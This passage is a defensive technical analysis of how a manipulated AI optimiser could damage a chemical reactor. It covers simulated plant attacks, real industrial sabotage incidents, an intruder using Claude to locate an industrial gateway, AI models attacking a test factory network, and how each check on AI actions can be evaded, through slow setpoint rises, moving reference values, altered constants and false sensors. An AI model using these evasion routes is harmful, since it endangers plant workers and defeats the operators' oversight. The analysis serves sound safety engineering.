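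The controller can fail to hold 355 K if the cooling saturates, meaning that it reaches its maximum. Suppose the coolant circuit can remove at most 1.3 times the heat that the reactor gives off at 350 K. The reactor reaches that output at 353.6 K. At 355 K the controller opens the coolant valve fully, but the temperature keeps climbing because the reaction gives off 1.44 times the original heat. By 360 K it gives off 2.04 times the original heat, and the shortfall in cooling is about five times as large as at 355 K. Returning the setpoint to 350 K would no longer help, because the valve is already fully open. Someone, or some other system, would have to stop the feed or remove heat another way.

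A brief cooling fault can start the same sequence. If a pump slows for a minute and the reactor warms from 350 K to 353 K, it will cool back down once the jacket returns to 340 K. At 355 K, the reactor will keep warming even with the jacket back at 340.6 K, unless the controller adds cooling. The margin at 350 K is also small. If the coolant stays above about 340.6 K, the reaction gives off more heat than the jacket removes at every reactor temperature, so the reactor's temperature cannot settle.

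### Fast, combined and slow damage

Runaway heating can cause harm quickly. As the contents heat up, they may boil or give off gas, and the pressure rises until a relief valve opens or something breaks. Speed matters because most safeguards need time to work. In *Rocking the pocket book*, a study of attacks on a simulated chemical plant, Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues (2015) point out that a safety shutdown minutes later is no use if the damage takes seconds. They cite a test in which researchers at Idaho National Laboratory remotely destroyed a power generator by pushing it past its safety limits.

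Settings that are individually normal can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the illustrative reactor's feed becomes 15% more concentrated and its heat output rises in proportion. At 350 K, the reactor then needs a temperature difference of 11.5 K, which is below the limit of 13.6 K. If only the temperature changes, rising to 353 K, the reactor needs 12.4 K, which is also below the limit, now 13.8 K. With both changes, it needs 14.3 K, which exceeds the 13.8 K limit, so the reactor is no longer stable without active control. Operators might have used each setting many times, and a high-temperature alarm set at 354 K would not sound.

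A harmful setpoint can damage equipment slowly without crossing any limit. Krotofil and colleagues describe how prolonged overstress shortens equipment life, and how moving a flow valve rapidly can form vapour bubbles in the liquid that eventually wear the valve out and make it leak. Heat can also shorten equipment life. If corrosion of the illustrative reactor's wall sped up with temperature as steeply as the reaction does, running at 355 K would shorten the wall's life from 20 years to about 14. Repeated swings in temperature or pressure can crack metal through fatigue, even if every swing stays within the permitted range.

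A trip gives little protection against slow damage because it responds to a threshold, not to accumulated wear. Inspections may find the damage, but staff could easily attribute a thinning wall or a leaking valve to age. A manipulated AI optimiser is well placed to cause slow damage because it may write setpoints every few minutes for years. The harm is usually less dramatic than a runaway, but a corroded pipe can still fail suddenly and release its contents.

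### Why optimisers leave less margin

If profit keeps rising with temperature up to the permitted limit, the optimiser's best permitted setpoint is the limit itself. The optimiser is designed to operate there, so even without manipulation it may already have used up much of the margin between normal operation and unsafe conditions.

The Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant on which Alhazmi tested a language model, shuts down automatically when reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa. Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, note from earlier work on the process that the cheapest operating pressure is as close as possible to that limit. Staying at least 100 kPa below it adds 5% to operating cost. A plant manager might reasonably consider 5% a lot to pay for a margin that may never be needed, and nothing makes an optimiser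 keep the margin unless engineers write it into the constraints or the objective.

The same manipulation does more harm when a plant has less margin. In the illustrative reactor, a false 5 K rise from 350 K increases the heat to 1.44 times its original level. If the optimiser had already moved the reactor to 353 K before the manipulation, the same rise would take it to 358 K and 1.78 times the heat at 350 K. The narrower range that Google set for its cooling AI avoids some of this problem.

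### Attacks on a simulated chemical plant

Researchers often study sabotage on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, because they can run it into its limits without hurting anyone. The plant makes two liquid products from gases, using reactions that give off heat. Krotofil and Cárdenas falsified 16 of its sensors, one at a time, while the composition of the feed varied. They tested each sensor twice, holding the false reading at the lowest or highest value the sensor had shown under those conditions without an attack, so no single reading was implausible. The plant shut down in 24 of the 32 cases, after about 20 minutes to 8 hours.

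The most obvious attack, making the pressure sensor read falsely low, was one of the slowest. The controller raised the real pressure, but the plant took 8 hours to reach its shutdown limit. If the attack stopped after 2 hours, the controller restored normal pressure within 3 hours. A falsely high temperature reading shut the plant down in about 20 minutes, also through high pressure. The controller was cooling a reactor that wasn't too hot, which probably slowed the reaction and let unreacted gas build up. A plant therefore can't assume that a cooler setpoint is safer. Krotofil and Cárdenas suggest ranking sensors and control loops by how quickly tampering with them threatens safety, and most closely watching those where the threat develops fastest.

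An attacker may need little knowledge of a plant to find a sensor they can manipulate to shut it down quickly. In *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge*, Esquivel-Vargas, Castellanos and colleagues (2022) ran 748 simulations of the same plant under two control designs. Their attacker had only a diagram of how the sensors, controllers and valves were connected, with no model of the chemistry and one chance to choose a sensor. On one control design, the attacker could use the diagram to pick a sensor that, when attacked, led to a shutdown in about 11 minutes. Attacking a randomly chosen sensor took 2.7 hours on average, excluding the one sensor that caused no shutdown.

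Those times are for arbitrary false sensor values. When Esquivel-Vargas and colleagues used only values that the sensor had shown in the past, the attack took a little over an hour on average with the attacker's chosen sensor and about a day with a random one. Software that rejects readings outside a sensor's normal history could therefore give operators some time, though it would not stop the attack.

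*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos, 2018) describes an attacker who can see every measurement and control signal. About two hours into one simulated attack, reactor pressure passed 3,000 kPa, a level at which Ghafouri and colleagues say the reactor could explode. They also calculated how far an attacker could falsify critical readings without setting off detectors that predict each sensor's reading from the others. Neural network detectors predicted normal readings more accurately than linear ones but often allowed larger falsifications.

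These studies falsified measurements, not setpoints. An ordinary controller responds to the gap between the measurement and the setpoint, so at first a reading that is 5 K too low has the same effect as a setpoint that is 5 K too high. The controller stops driving the temperature up once the process reaches a raised setpoint, but a reading frozen at a false value never changes, so the controller keeps driving the temperature up until something else intervenes. The times to shutdown are therefore a poor guide to the effect of a modest setpoint change, which might take much longer to reach a limit or never reach one. They are closer to what would happen if a manipulated optimiser kept raising its target.

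In most of these runs, the simulated plant's automatic shutdown worked because the attackers did not tamper with it. Krotofil and Cárdenas's model also lacks the override controls that many plants use to take over a valve before a limit is reached, and it has no operators who could notice a problem. The results give a rough idea of how soon a plant might come to depend on its last automatic protection, but not of how often that protection would fail.

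### Damage in real plants

Digital manipulation can break equipment. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, the Stuxnet malware was in use as early as 2009, destroyed uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz facility, and is widely recognised as the first confirmed cyberattack designed to damage critical infrastructure. Krotofil and colleagues write that one version worked by exceeding safety limits and another by wearing the equipment out.

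In May 2026, refrigeration engineers went to an Israeli food producer's plant because its cold rooms were warming up, and expected a mechanical fault. Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant* reports that they found altered setpoints and safety limits, and valves switched to manual and held open. The intruder had also locked them out of the central controller by changing its login. Relief valves vented carbon dioxide, the plant's refrigerant, and three compressors were destroyed. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* explains that liquid carbon dioxide had flooded the compressors.

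The plant had two refrigeration systems. On the older one, the intruder changed only settings, such as temperatures and alarm limits, and the engineers corrected them the same night. The serious damage was on the newer system, where the intruder also took direct control of valves. This suggests that an optimiser that can move valves could do much more damage than one that can write only setpoints. Both articles rely on Profero, the security firm that handled the response, which attributes the attack to an Iranian state-directed group. No malware ran on the controllers, so scanning them for it would have found nothing.

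In October 2026, attackers set refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets to 50 °C, as ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack* reports. The heat set off sprinklers, which flooded some shops, and there were reports of fires. One store manager believed the attack had started at about 11 p.m., but nobody noticed until a delivery driver found the stockroom flooded at 4 a.m. A second wave in November hit at least six countries. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) describes a butcher in Athens whose refrigeration unit had been set to 150 °C. No refrigerator needs a setpoint that high, so even a very loose limit in the controller would have blocked it.

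Some intruders have also interfered with safety functions. IOActive's *Iranian-Affiliated Actors Expand PLC Targeting to Siemens and Schneider Electric* (2026), a security vendor's summary of a US government advisory, reports that attackers reprogrammed one victim's controllers to disable safety shutdown and alarm functions. Unsafe conditions could then develop without warning to operators. The advisory itself, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), from the FBI, CISA and other agencies, adds that the campaign manipulated data on operator displays. Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems to sabotage factories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that other attacks have burst pipes and started fires.

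Many attacks stop a plant without damaging it. In December 2025, intruders switched controllers at a Polish heat and power plant into stop mode, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN* reports that the outage was short and no customers lost power. Attacks with any physical effect are still rare. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, though such a count can include only attacks that became public.

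None of these accounts describes a manipulated AI optimiser that injured anyone or damaged equipment. In the supermarket attacks, the intruders changed ordinary internet-connected controllers, some with default passwords, and officials and security experts saw no sign that AI was involved. An AI optimiser may still have been manipulated without being recognised, since few plants have had one for long and the engineers in Israel at first mistook sabotage for a mechanical fault. The case for concern currently rests on simulations and on attacks against conventional controls, which an optimiser with write access can also command.

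### How much an attacker needs to know

Someone who has broken into a control system may still not know how to do much harm. Krotofil and colleagues argue that an attacker who blindly overheats a tank will probably only trigger the emergency shutdown and the relief valves. To do more, the attacker has to learn what each valve affects, how long the effect takes and which interlocks would block it. Ten engineers designing the same plant might choose different pumps, pipes and control loops, so knowledge of one site only partly applies to another. Some details, such as the exact time a disturbance takes to travel along a pipe, don't appear in any diagram. An intruder has to find them by experimenting on the live process, which gives staff a chance to notice.

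How much an attacker needs to know depends on the damage they want to cause. Anyone can work out that a freezer should not be at 50 °C. An attacker needed only the diagram in the Tennessee Eastman study to shut the plant down, but one who wants an explosion also has to defeat the shutdown. Help Net Security contrasts the Israeli compressors, which someone destroyed using knowledge of refrigeration, with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security vendor Darktrace found that an error in ZionSiphon's code made it delete itself, and that the function meant to raise chlorine levels and pressure only added text to a file.

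An attacker who changes an AI optimiser's objective may need to know less about the plant, because the optimiser already contains a model of how the plant responds and uses it to calculate which setpoints will achieve the new goal. This is a reason to protect the model, objective and constraint files at least as carefully as the plant's engineering drawings.

General-purpose AI models may also supply knowledge that an attacker lacks. The clearest case so far is an intrusion at the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to the security vendor Dragos, as reported by Help Net Security, the intruder was looking for data to steal until Anthropic's Claude identified an industrial gateway on the network as a valuable target. Claude had identified the gateway's purpose, which the intruder apparently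 had not recognised. On the intruder's instructions, Claude then tried to guess passwords, but failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the controls.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes a laboratory test in which Booz Allen, a US contractor that sells cybersecurity services, had AI models attack an isolated copy of a factory network. The network had hundreds of devices, including real controllers and a robotic arm. The testers gave the models the boundaries of the network but no engineering documents. The models achieved all eight objectives, and in the last one they took control of the arm and moved it. One run took just over 16 minutes to get from the outer perimeter to acting inside the control zone. A model also identified a protective relay as critical to safety without any hint, and another run found a single gateway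 with open connections to 14 industrial devices.

The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer could have done, but they did in one run what used to take several specialists days. Ordinary defences slowed them down, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. A person had to approve every physical action, so the 16 minutes is not a measure of the time to an accident. Booz Allen is a vendor and built the network itself, so the result is weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed in a well-defended plant. It does show that AI can now do much of the work of getting in and finding the important equipment.

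The Booz Allen test did not cover damaging a reactor past its safeguards, which requires more process knowledge than moving a robotic arm. However, the language model's correct diagnoses in Alhazmi's experiment suggest that models have some relevant knowledge. The model may have known the Tennessee Eastman plant unusually well, because published research has described it since 1993, whereas the details of a real plant are mostly private. But attackers may be able to obtain the plant-specific details that a general model lacks. TechTarget reports that, according to Dragos, several groups are now mapping control loops and stealing configuration files and alarm data from industrial sites.

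## Checks between the optimiser and the controller

An action check is a test that a proposed AI action must pass before it reaches the basic control system. Because it examines the action itself, it can stop a harmful setpoint whether the cause was a false measurement, a poisoned model or an altered command. Checks range from comparing the action with a fixed number to simulating the plant several hours ahead. More elaborate checks can stop more harmful actions, but they need more information about the plant, and some of that information may be false.

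The illustrative reactor shows the differences. It normally runs at 350 K. At 353.6 K it gives off as much heat as its cooling can remove, and above about 354.6 K it is unstable without active control. Suppose a manipulated optimiser tries to move the setpoint to 355 K.

### Permitted actions

The simplest check is a list of the actions the AI may take. The list in Alhazmi's experiment left out valve commands, so even a manipulated model could not have sent one through that interface. This restriction is valuable because the worst damage at the Israeli refrigeration plant occurred where the intruder controlled valves directly.

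The list has to cover every route to the equipment. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) draw on experience with language-model agents that operate X-ray instruments at a US laboratory. They recommend a separate gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. By default the agent can only read through it, and engineers open write access only to the channels that a task needs. Changing the agent's code does not lift the restriction, because the gateway runs elsewhere. Du and colleagues also warn against relying on written instructions to the model, because it may misapply them. They do not report testing their advice against an intruder.

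A program that connects directly to the controllers bypasses the gateway. Even if every command goes through the gateway, a list cannot stop the move to 355 K, because changing the reactor's temperature setpoint is the optimiser's job and any useful list must allow it.

### Limits on value, speed and total movement

Absolute limits are the lowest and highest values that the AI may request. Checking a request against them requires only the proposed value. If engineers set the reactor's limits at 345 K and 356 K years ago to cover several grades of product, a setpoint of 355 K passes the check.

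The engineers could lower the upper limit to 353 K, which is safe with the normal feed. But if the feed becomes 15% more concentrated, the reactor's cooling reaches its maximum capacity at about 351.7 K. A fixed limit has to be safe with the worst feed the plant will ever receive, so it reduces the yield somewhat whenever the feed is normal. Managers may then press for a higher limit.

A rate limit restricts how fast the setpoint can move. A limit of 0.5 K per hour blocks a sudden jump from 350 K to 355 K but allows the same rise over ten hours. An optimiser that writes every five minutes would add about 0.04 K each time, which an operator is unlikely to notice, and the reactor would reach its maximum cooling capacity after 7.2 hours. The limit therefore protects the plant only if a person or an automatic system intervenes during the delay. If the same limit applies to decreases and to operators,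 returning to 350 K takes another ten hours, so operators need a separate, faster way to lower the setpoint.

Even with a limit on the size of each move, the AI could change a setpoint quickly by making many small moves in succession. Alhazmi's checks combined a maximum move size with a waiting time before the next change to the same setpoint, and capped the number of actions in each run.

A cumulative limit restricts how far a setpoint can move in total from an approved value. If the AI may move the reactor no more than 2 K from 350 K, the slow rise stops at 352 K after four hours. The check relies on a stored copy of the approved value, so an intruder who can change that value can defeat the check. The check also fails if the reference moves with the setpoint. If the software measures the 2 K from the setpoint at midnight each day, the optimiser can reach 355 K on the third day. The reference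 should therefore be a fixed value, protected in the same way as the master copy of the limits.

Even a sound cumulative limit on the temperature setpoint does not account for other variables, such as feed concentration. With the more concentrated feed, the reactor at 352 K gives off 1.33 times its original heat, but the cooling can remove only 1.3 times that original amount. The temperature will therefore keep climbing, even though the setpoint is within 2 K of its approved value.

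### Checks against the current state of the plant

The same setpoint can be safe in one state of the plant and dangerous in another. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) prove that no check can distinguish the two cases if it reads only the command. Their main example is a command to set a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute. The command is acceptable when the protective beam around the machine, called a light curtain, is clear, and forbidden when something interrupts the beam.

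To prove this, let f(c) be any rule that decides from the command c alone. The correct answers in the two states are opposite, but f gives the same answer in both, so it is wrong in one of them. Guessing at random does no better. If the rule allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the unsafe state, so the expected number of correct answers across the two states is q + (1 − q) = 1. A better language model has the same limit, because its input does not include which state applies.

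Taukoor and colleagues then tested four fairly small language models on 15 such pairs of states. A pair counted only if the model answered correctly for both states. Given the command alone, or the command and the safety rules, no model could reliably tell the states apart. One allowed every command and another refused them all. When the researchers added the machine's state, the models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15, but the same rules had defined the correct answers, so its score shows only that the information was sufficient. The sample is small and the researchers wrote most of the rules themselves. Still, the results favour using ordinary code for this kind of check when engineers can write the rule down.

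For the reactor, such a rule can use the stability condition from the heat balance. Let T be the present temperature and D the measured difference between the reactor and its coolant. For a proposed temperature T′, the check calculates:

predicted difference: D′ = D × exp[9000 × (1/T − 1/T′)]

stability margin: T′²/9000 − D′

With the normal feed, D is 10 K. At a setpoint of 355 K, the predicted difference is 14.4 K and the limit is 14.0 K, so the margin is −0.4 K and the check rejects that setpoint. If the plant requires a margin of at least 1 K, the highest permitted setpoint is about 353.5 K. With the more concentrated feed, D rises to 11.5 K and the highest permitted setpoint falls to about 351.4 K. In both cases the heat stays within the capacity of the cooling.

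| Check | Jump from 350 K to 355 K | Rise to 355 K at 0.5 K per hour | Slow rise to 352 K with 15% more concentrated feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setpoint between 345 K and 356 K | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| No more than 0.5 K per hour | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| No more than 2 K from 350 K | Refused | Refused above 352 K | Allowed |
| Stability margin of at least 1 K | Refused | Refused above 353.5 K | Refused above 351.4 K |

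The stability check needs two temperatures, measured while the reactor is steady, and the constant 9,000. If someone changed the constant to 5,000 in the check's settings, 355 K would appear to have a margin of 13 K, so these settings need the same protection as the limits.

The state can also change after the check. Taukoor and colleagues say a plant must ensure that changes between checking and execution don't invalidate the decision. The problem lasts longer for a reactor, because a setpoint may stay in force for hours. A setpoint of 353 K could pass in the morning and become dangerous when a new batch of feed arrives in the afternoon. The plant should keep repeating the check for as long as the setpoint applies, even if the AI proposes nothing new.

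### Simulating the consequences

A stability rule covers one known hazard, but a simulation can reveal others, such as a tank that slowly empties because of a change elsewhere in the plant. Alhazmi's check simulated six hours of operation with and without each setpoint change. It rejected a change that would cause a trip that doing nothing would avoid, or bring a trip forward by more than six minutes. It also rejected changes that cut too far into the pressure or temperature margin, unless doing nothing would cut into it as much. This comparison is sensible in an emergency, when every option may be risky.

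A simulation of the illustrative reactor gives the right result for 355 K only if it uses the real cooling capacity. At the correct figure of 1.3 times the normal heat, the simulated coolant valve opens fully and the temperature still rises. If the model still uses an old figure of 1.5, from before deposits built up in the coolant circuit, the simulated reactor holds steady at 355 K and the action passes. Alhazmi's simulator had a similar weakness because it used a model of the normal plant and had no information about the true disturbance. It could therefore predict that an action was safe when that action later contributed to a trip.

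Claude Sonnet-5's record of 39 successful runs out of 39 did not depend on these checks. It achieved the same result after Alhazmi removed the simulation check, and again with every check removed, although the list of permitted actions stayed in place. In the original runs, the simulation rejected no actions and the simpler checks rejected three, all at or just beyond a limit. The result is therefore evidence about the language model and its prepared actions, but provides little evidence of how well the checks would restrain a manipulated model, because they had almost nothing to stop.

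Alhazmi also ran Sonnet-5 with less reasoning effort, and two other models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across all four configurations, 3 of 156 runs ended in a trip. In one, Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a change in the feed for a sticking valve. In one GLM-5.2 run, the model reacted to a disturbance that would have passed without help, and its corrections drained a vessel after more than 16 hours. In the other, it made a correct diagnosis, switched to a wrong one, and overfilled the same vessel.

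Both of GLM-5.2's failures developed through sequences of actions that were each admissible. Alhazmi explains that the check examined one action at a time over a fixed period, and proposes checking the trajectory as it develops. The slow rise to 355 K would also pass a check on single actions, because a simulation of one 0.5 K step looks harmless. The plant could instead simulate the reactor with the recent trend continuing for another ten hours. The disturbances in Alhazmi's runs were ordinary process upsets, not attacks. An attacker might deliberately look for admissible actions that together cause a failure, so the rate of 3 in 156 does not indicate how often a manipulated optimiser would succeed.

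### Combining checks

A plant that uses several checks has to decide what happens when they disagree. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, a framework for judging actions that language models propose for industrial plants, use five pass-or-fail gates:

1. The record of the proposed action is complete and valid.
2. The evidence it cites exists, is current and supports the decision.
3. The action addresses the relevant hazard.
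4. The AI has the authority to take the action, and the plant's procedures permit it.
5. The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

An action that fails any gate is ineligible, however well it does on the others. The framework scores the actions that pass every gate, with 30% of the weight on physical consequences. With a weighted average alone, an action that got zero for physical consequences and full marks on everything else would still score 0.7 out of 1.

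Two other rules help against manipulation. An AI cannot gain authority by asserting that a wider action is necessary. It can also pass by proposing to verify a reading, hold the present settings or refer the decision to a person, so it does not have to act on doubtful evidence. All the verdicts depend on a plant profile that engineers write, so a wrong procedure or limit there can produce a wrong verdict. Misra and colleagues designed ADMITBench to test proposals offline and do not present it as a live safeguard.

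Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, put the gates to work in a simulated plant that makes acetone. They also helped to write ADMITBench, so this is not an independent test of it. They created 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, including failed pumps, lost cooling, leaks and a false pressure reading. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then tried four language models with five ways of validating each action:

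- **Basic check only:** the command had to have a valid format and a setpoint within range, as in all five designs.
- **Language-model judge:** a second call to the same model approved or rejected the action.
- **Simulation:** a copy of the plant ran for 30 minutes with the proposed action.
- **Four gates:** the action had to pass the first four ADMIT gates.
- **Five gates:** the action also had to pass a 30-minute simulation.

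The table gives the number of scenarios, out of 20, in which the plant stopped.

| Model | Basic check only | Language-model judge | Simulation | Four gates | Five gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

With the first three models, validated agents reduced the stops from 18 to between 5 and 8. But they had only 7 stops with the basic check, so most of the improvement came from having an agent respond to the fault. The extra validation made a large difference only for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model. The four gates cut its stops from 13 to 7, and the judge raised them to 15.

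Some of that improvement came from getting the small model to act, which has little to do with blocking bad actions. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the model started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes with the gates and did nothing without them. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the form it had to complete may have guided it towards a usable command. This helps with recovering from faults, but it does not show that the gates would stop a harmful command.

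Another set of runs is closer to how an optimiser works, because GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. The plant stopped in 9 scenarios with the basic check, 11 with the judge, and 5 with either the simulation or the four gates. In one scenario with a leaking drum, the agent with only the basic check lowered the drum's target level to a value within the permitted range. This drew out more liquid and stopped the plant after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 minutes without an agent. In the same scenario, the agent with the simulation check reduced the plant's throughput and kept it running until the leak ended.

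The judge's weak results are a reason for caution about using one language model to approve another's actions. In this test, the same model proposed the actions and judged them, so both steps could share its errors. If an attacker had planted instructions in the plant's documents, the judge might also have read and followed them.

Vyas and Mercangöz came closest to testing manipulation when they gave the gates a bad proposal, prepared in advance, for each of the 20 scenarios. The gates blocked 12 and let eight through. Of the blocked proposals, four were attempts to bypass a protective function, six requested an emergency action without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure. Because this demonstration used fixed examples, the 60% block rate may not hold against a determined attacker.

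The main results also come from single runs under favourable conditions. The simulation check used an exact copy of the plant, which no real plant has. The researchers also paused the plant's clock during each decision, whereas a real plant would have kept changing. With the simulation check, decisions took about two minutes on average for GPT-5 nano and nearly seven for Mistral 7B.

### A filter that corrects the action

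The checks so far mostly accept or refuse an action. A safety filter replaces it with the nearest action that keeps the plant in a safe set of states. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, describe a common form, which comes to this:

choose the u closest to u_AI, subject to h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(xₖ)

Here u_AI is the action the AI requested, and h measures the distance to the edge of the safe set, with zero at the edge and negative values outside. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining distance that one action may use up. If the plant starts inside the safe set and every step satisfies this rule, h can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

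Suppose the reactor's edge is 353 K, so that h = 353 − T, γ is 0.2, and the reactor reaches each new setpoint before the next decision. At 350 K the distance to the edge is 3 K, and at least 2.4 K must remain after one step. The filter therefore lowers a requested setpoint of 355 K to 350.6 K. If the optimiser keeps sending 355 K, the next setpoint is about 351.1 K, and the reactor is at about 352.7 K after ten steps but never reaches 353 K.

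The filter needs the present state, a model of how the plant responds to an action, and the boundary of the safe set. An action that satisfies the rule must also be available at every point in the set. If the engineers put the edge at 356 K, the reactor could reach a temperature at which even full cooling could not stop the rise, and no coolant setting would satisfy the rule. A change in the plant can have the same effect. With the more concentrated feed, the cooling can no longer stop the temperature rise once the reactor is above 351.7 K, so a filter with a fixed edge at 353 K would not protect it. Using the stability margin as h would let the edge move with the feed.

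A filter can also conceal manipulation, because a corrected setpoint looks like normal operation, whereas a refusal is visible. In the example, a manipulated optimiser can still bring the reactor close to its safe limit and hold it there, leaving almost no margin for other faults. Operators should see how far the filter has changed each request, and a persistent difference should raise an alarm.

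### Switching to a trusted controller

A plant can also take control away from the AI when its actions look unsafe. Misra and colleagues trace this idea to the Simplex architecture, in which an advanced controller runs only while a simpler, trusted part of the system can keep the plant safe or transfer control to a verified backup. Black-Box Simplex, a later version, works even when nobody can inspect the advanced controller. This suits AI, because engineers have to verify only the backup and the switch. Unlike a shutdown function, the backup can keep the plant producing.

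Engineers must determine the states from which the backup can still recover and set the switch to act before the process leaves them. For the reactor, the backup could be an ordinary temperature controller with a setpoint of 350 K. It has to take over before the temperature reaches 353.6 K, because above that point the reactor would keep heating up even with the coolant valve fully open. The engineers also have to allow for delays in the measurement and the valve, so they might set the switch at 352.5 K, although that would still be too late with the more concentrated feed.

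The backup needs its own stored setpoint, because if it held the last value, it would keep a manipulated setpoint of 355 K. The judge and the gates in OperAItor have a similar limitation. After repeated refusals, they send no new command and leave the existing setpoints in place. This is reasonable if those setpoints are sound, but it does not correct any that an earlier manipulation has already changed.

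A plant can also switch to its backup when the AI takes too long to decide. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that must find an acceptable plan within a fixed time. If they don't, control passes to a safety fallback. An intruder could force the switch by delaying the AI. The plant would lose some efficiency, but that is usually much less harmful than an unsafe setpoint. A backup that shares a login or a computer with the AI is a more serious weakness, because an intruder could alter both.

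### When the check uses the same false measurements

A check that depends on the plant's state usually has to get it from sensors. If the same sensors gave the optimiser false readings, the check may repeat its mistake. Suppose the reactor's feed is 15% more concentrated, which brings the coolant down to 338.5 K, but someone has altered the coolant thermometer to read 340 K. The stability check then uses a difference of 10 K between the reactor and the coolant instead of 11.5 K. For a setpoint of 353 K, it calculates a margin of 1.4 K and allows the change. The true margin is −0.5 K, and at 353 K the reactor would give off 1.43 times its original heat, more than the cooling can remove.

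The simpler limits are more robust here because they do not use measurements. A rule that the setpoint may move at most 2 K from its approved value still holds when every thermometer is wrong. However, it restricts only the setpoint. If the reactor's own thermometer reads 5 K low, the basic control system will heat the reactor to 355 K while the setpoint stays at 350 K. A check on the AI's actions cannot prevent this, because the AI has not proposed anything.

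Neither plant simulation tested this problem fully. Alhazmi added no sensor faults. OperAItor included a pressure sensor that read 1.2 bar low, but its simulation check started from the true state of the simulated plant. The check could therefore avoid this error, which a check in a real plant could not do without other evidence.

Tan and colleagues studied how a safety filter could work when some sensor readings are false. They assume an attacker who knows the plant and the defence completely, but who can falsify at most s of the p sensors and cannot switch to different ones. The filter considers every plant state consistent with the readings of at least p − s sensors. It then chooses the action closest to the AI's request among those that would be safe in all of these states.

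Ignoring measurement noise, three thermometers on the reactor would be enough to deal with one false reading, because the two correct readings would agree. In general, the filter can determine the true state despite s false readings if the remaining readings would still determine it after any 2s sensors were removed. With two thermometers, the filter may have to allow for both readings. If they show 350 K and 352.5 K, and the filter has its edge at 353 K and γ at 0.2, as before, the first reading would permit a rise of 0.6 K and the second a rise of 0.1 K, so the filter allows 0.1 K. The plant stays safe whichever thermometer is right, but the optimiser has much less freedom.

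In one simulation, Tan and colleagues falsified 5 of the 11 sensors on an unstable system with four state variables. The false readings followed a plausible path from a wrong starting point. Each part of the system's behaviour was visible to nine sensors, so five false sensors could outnumber four correct ones, and a majority vote could have chosen the wrong state. The system left its safe region without a filter but stayed inside with one. A complete search must check 462 possible groups of five false sensors, and this number grows quickly as a plant adds sensors. Tan and colleagues therefore developed a faster method that assumes a worst case, but it changes the requested action more than necessary.

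This method applies to linear systems without measurement noise, but a reactor's heat output rises exponentially and its sensors are noisy. Related work has begun to address both problems. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) accounts for measurement noise, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear systems.

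Assuming a limit on the number of false sensors is harder to justify in a plant, where one login may give access to every thermometer. Measurements of a different kind may be more useful, provided they use a separate connection. If the reactor is really at 355 K with plenty of unreacted material, the coolant will be removing as much heat as it can, about 30% more than usual. A flow meter and two thermometers on the coolant circuit could show this even while the reactor's own thermometer reads 350 K.

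## How a safety instrumented system limits the harm

If a harmful setpoint gets past every check, or if the tampering never shows in the AI's actions, the plant depends on its safety instrumented system (SIS). The SIS trips at a fixed limit, whatever the cause, without assessing the AI's recommendation. Engineers can calculate how well this works against accidents, but some of those calculations are not valid against an attacker.

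### One safety function, from sensor to valve

*Model-Based Risk Assessment for Cyber Physical Systems Security* (Tantawy, Erradi and colleagues, 2020) describes a test plant that combines a simulated reactor with a working control network. Like the illustrative reactor, it has a reaction that gives off heat and a coolant jacket. The high-temperature function has its own sensor, separate from the basic control system's, which sends readings to a logic solver, a computer that runs the safety logic. When the reading reaches the limit, the logic solver closes one shutdown valve on the feed, to stop more reactant entering, and another on the outlet, to keep the contents in the vessel. The temperature controller moves a separate coolant valve, so changing the controller's setpoint cannot hold the shutdown valves open.

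Data passes from the SIS to the basic control system but not back, and the operators' screens have no direct connection to the SIS. One SIS function closes the reactor's feed valve if the reactor overheats. The researchers' hazard analysis lists ten or more deaths as a possible result of overheating, and no other independent protection against it. A second function closes the same valve when the reactor is too full, so one stuck valve could make both fail.

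Equipment can fail to carry out a correct trip command. In the simulated plant with eleven safety functions that Vyas and Mercangöz used, the safety logic can command a hydrogen vent to open fully while a fault holds it at 20% of its capacity.

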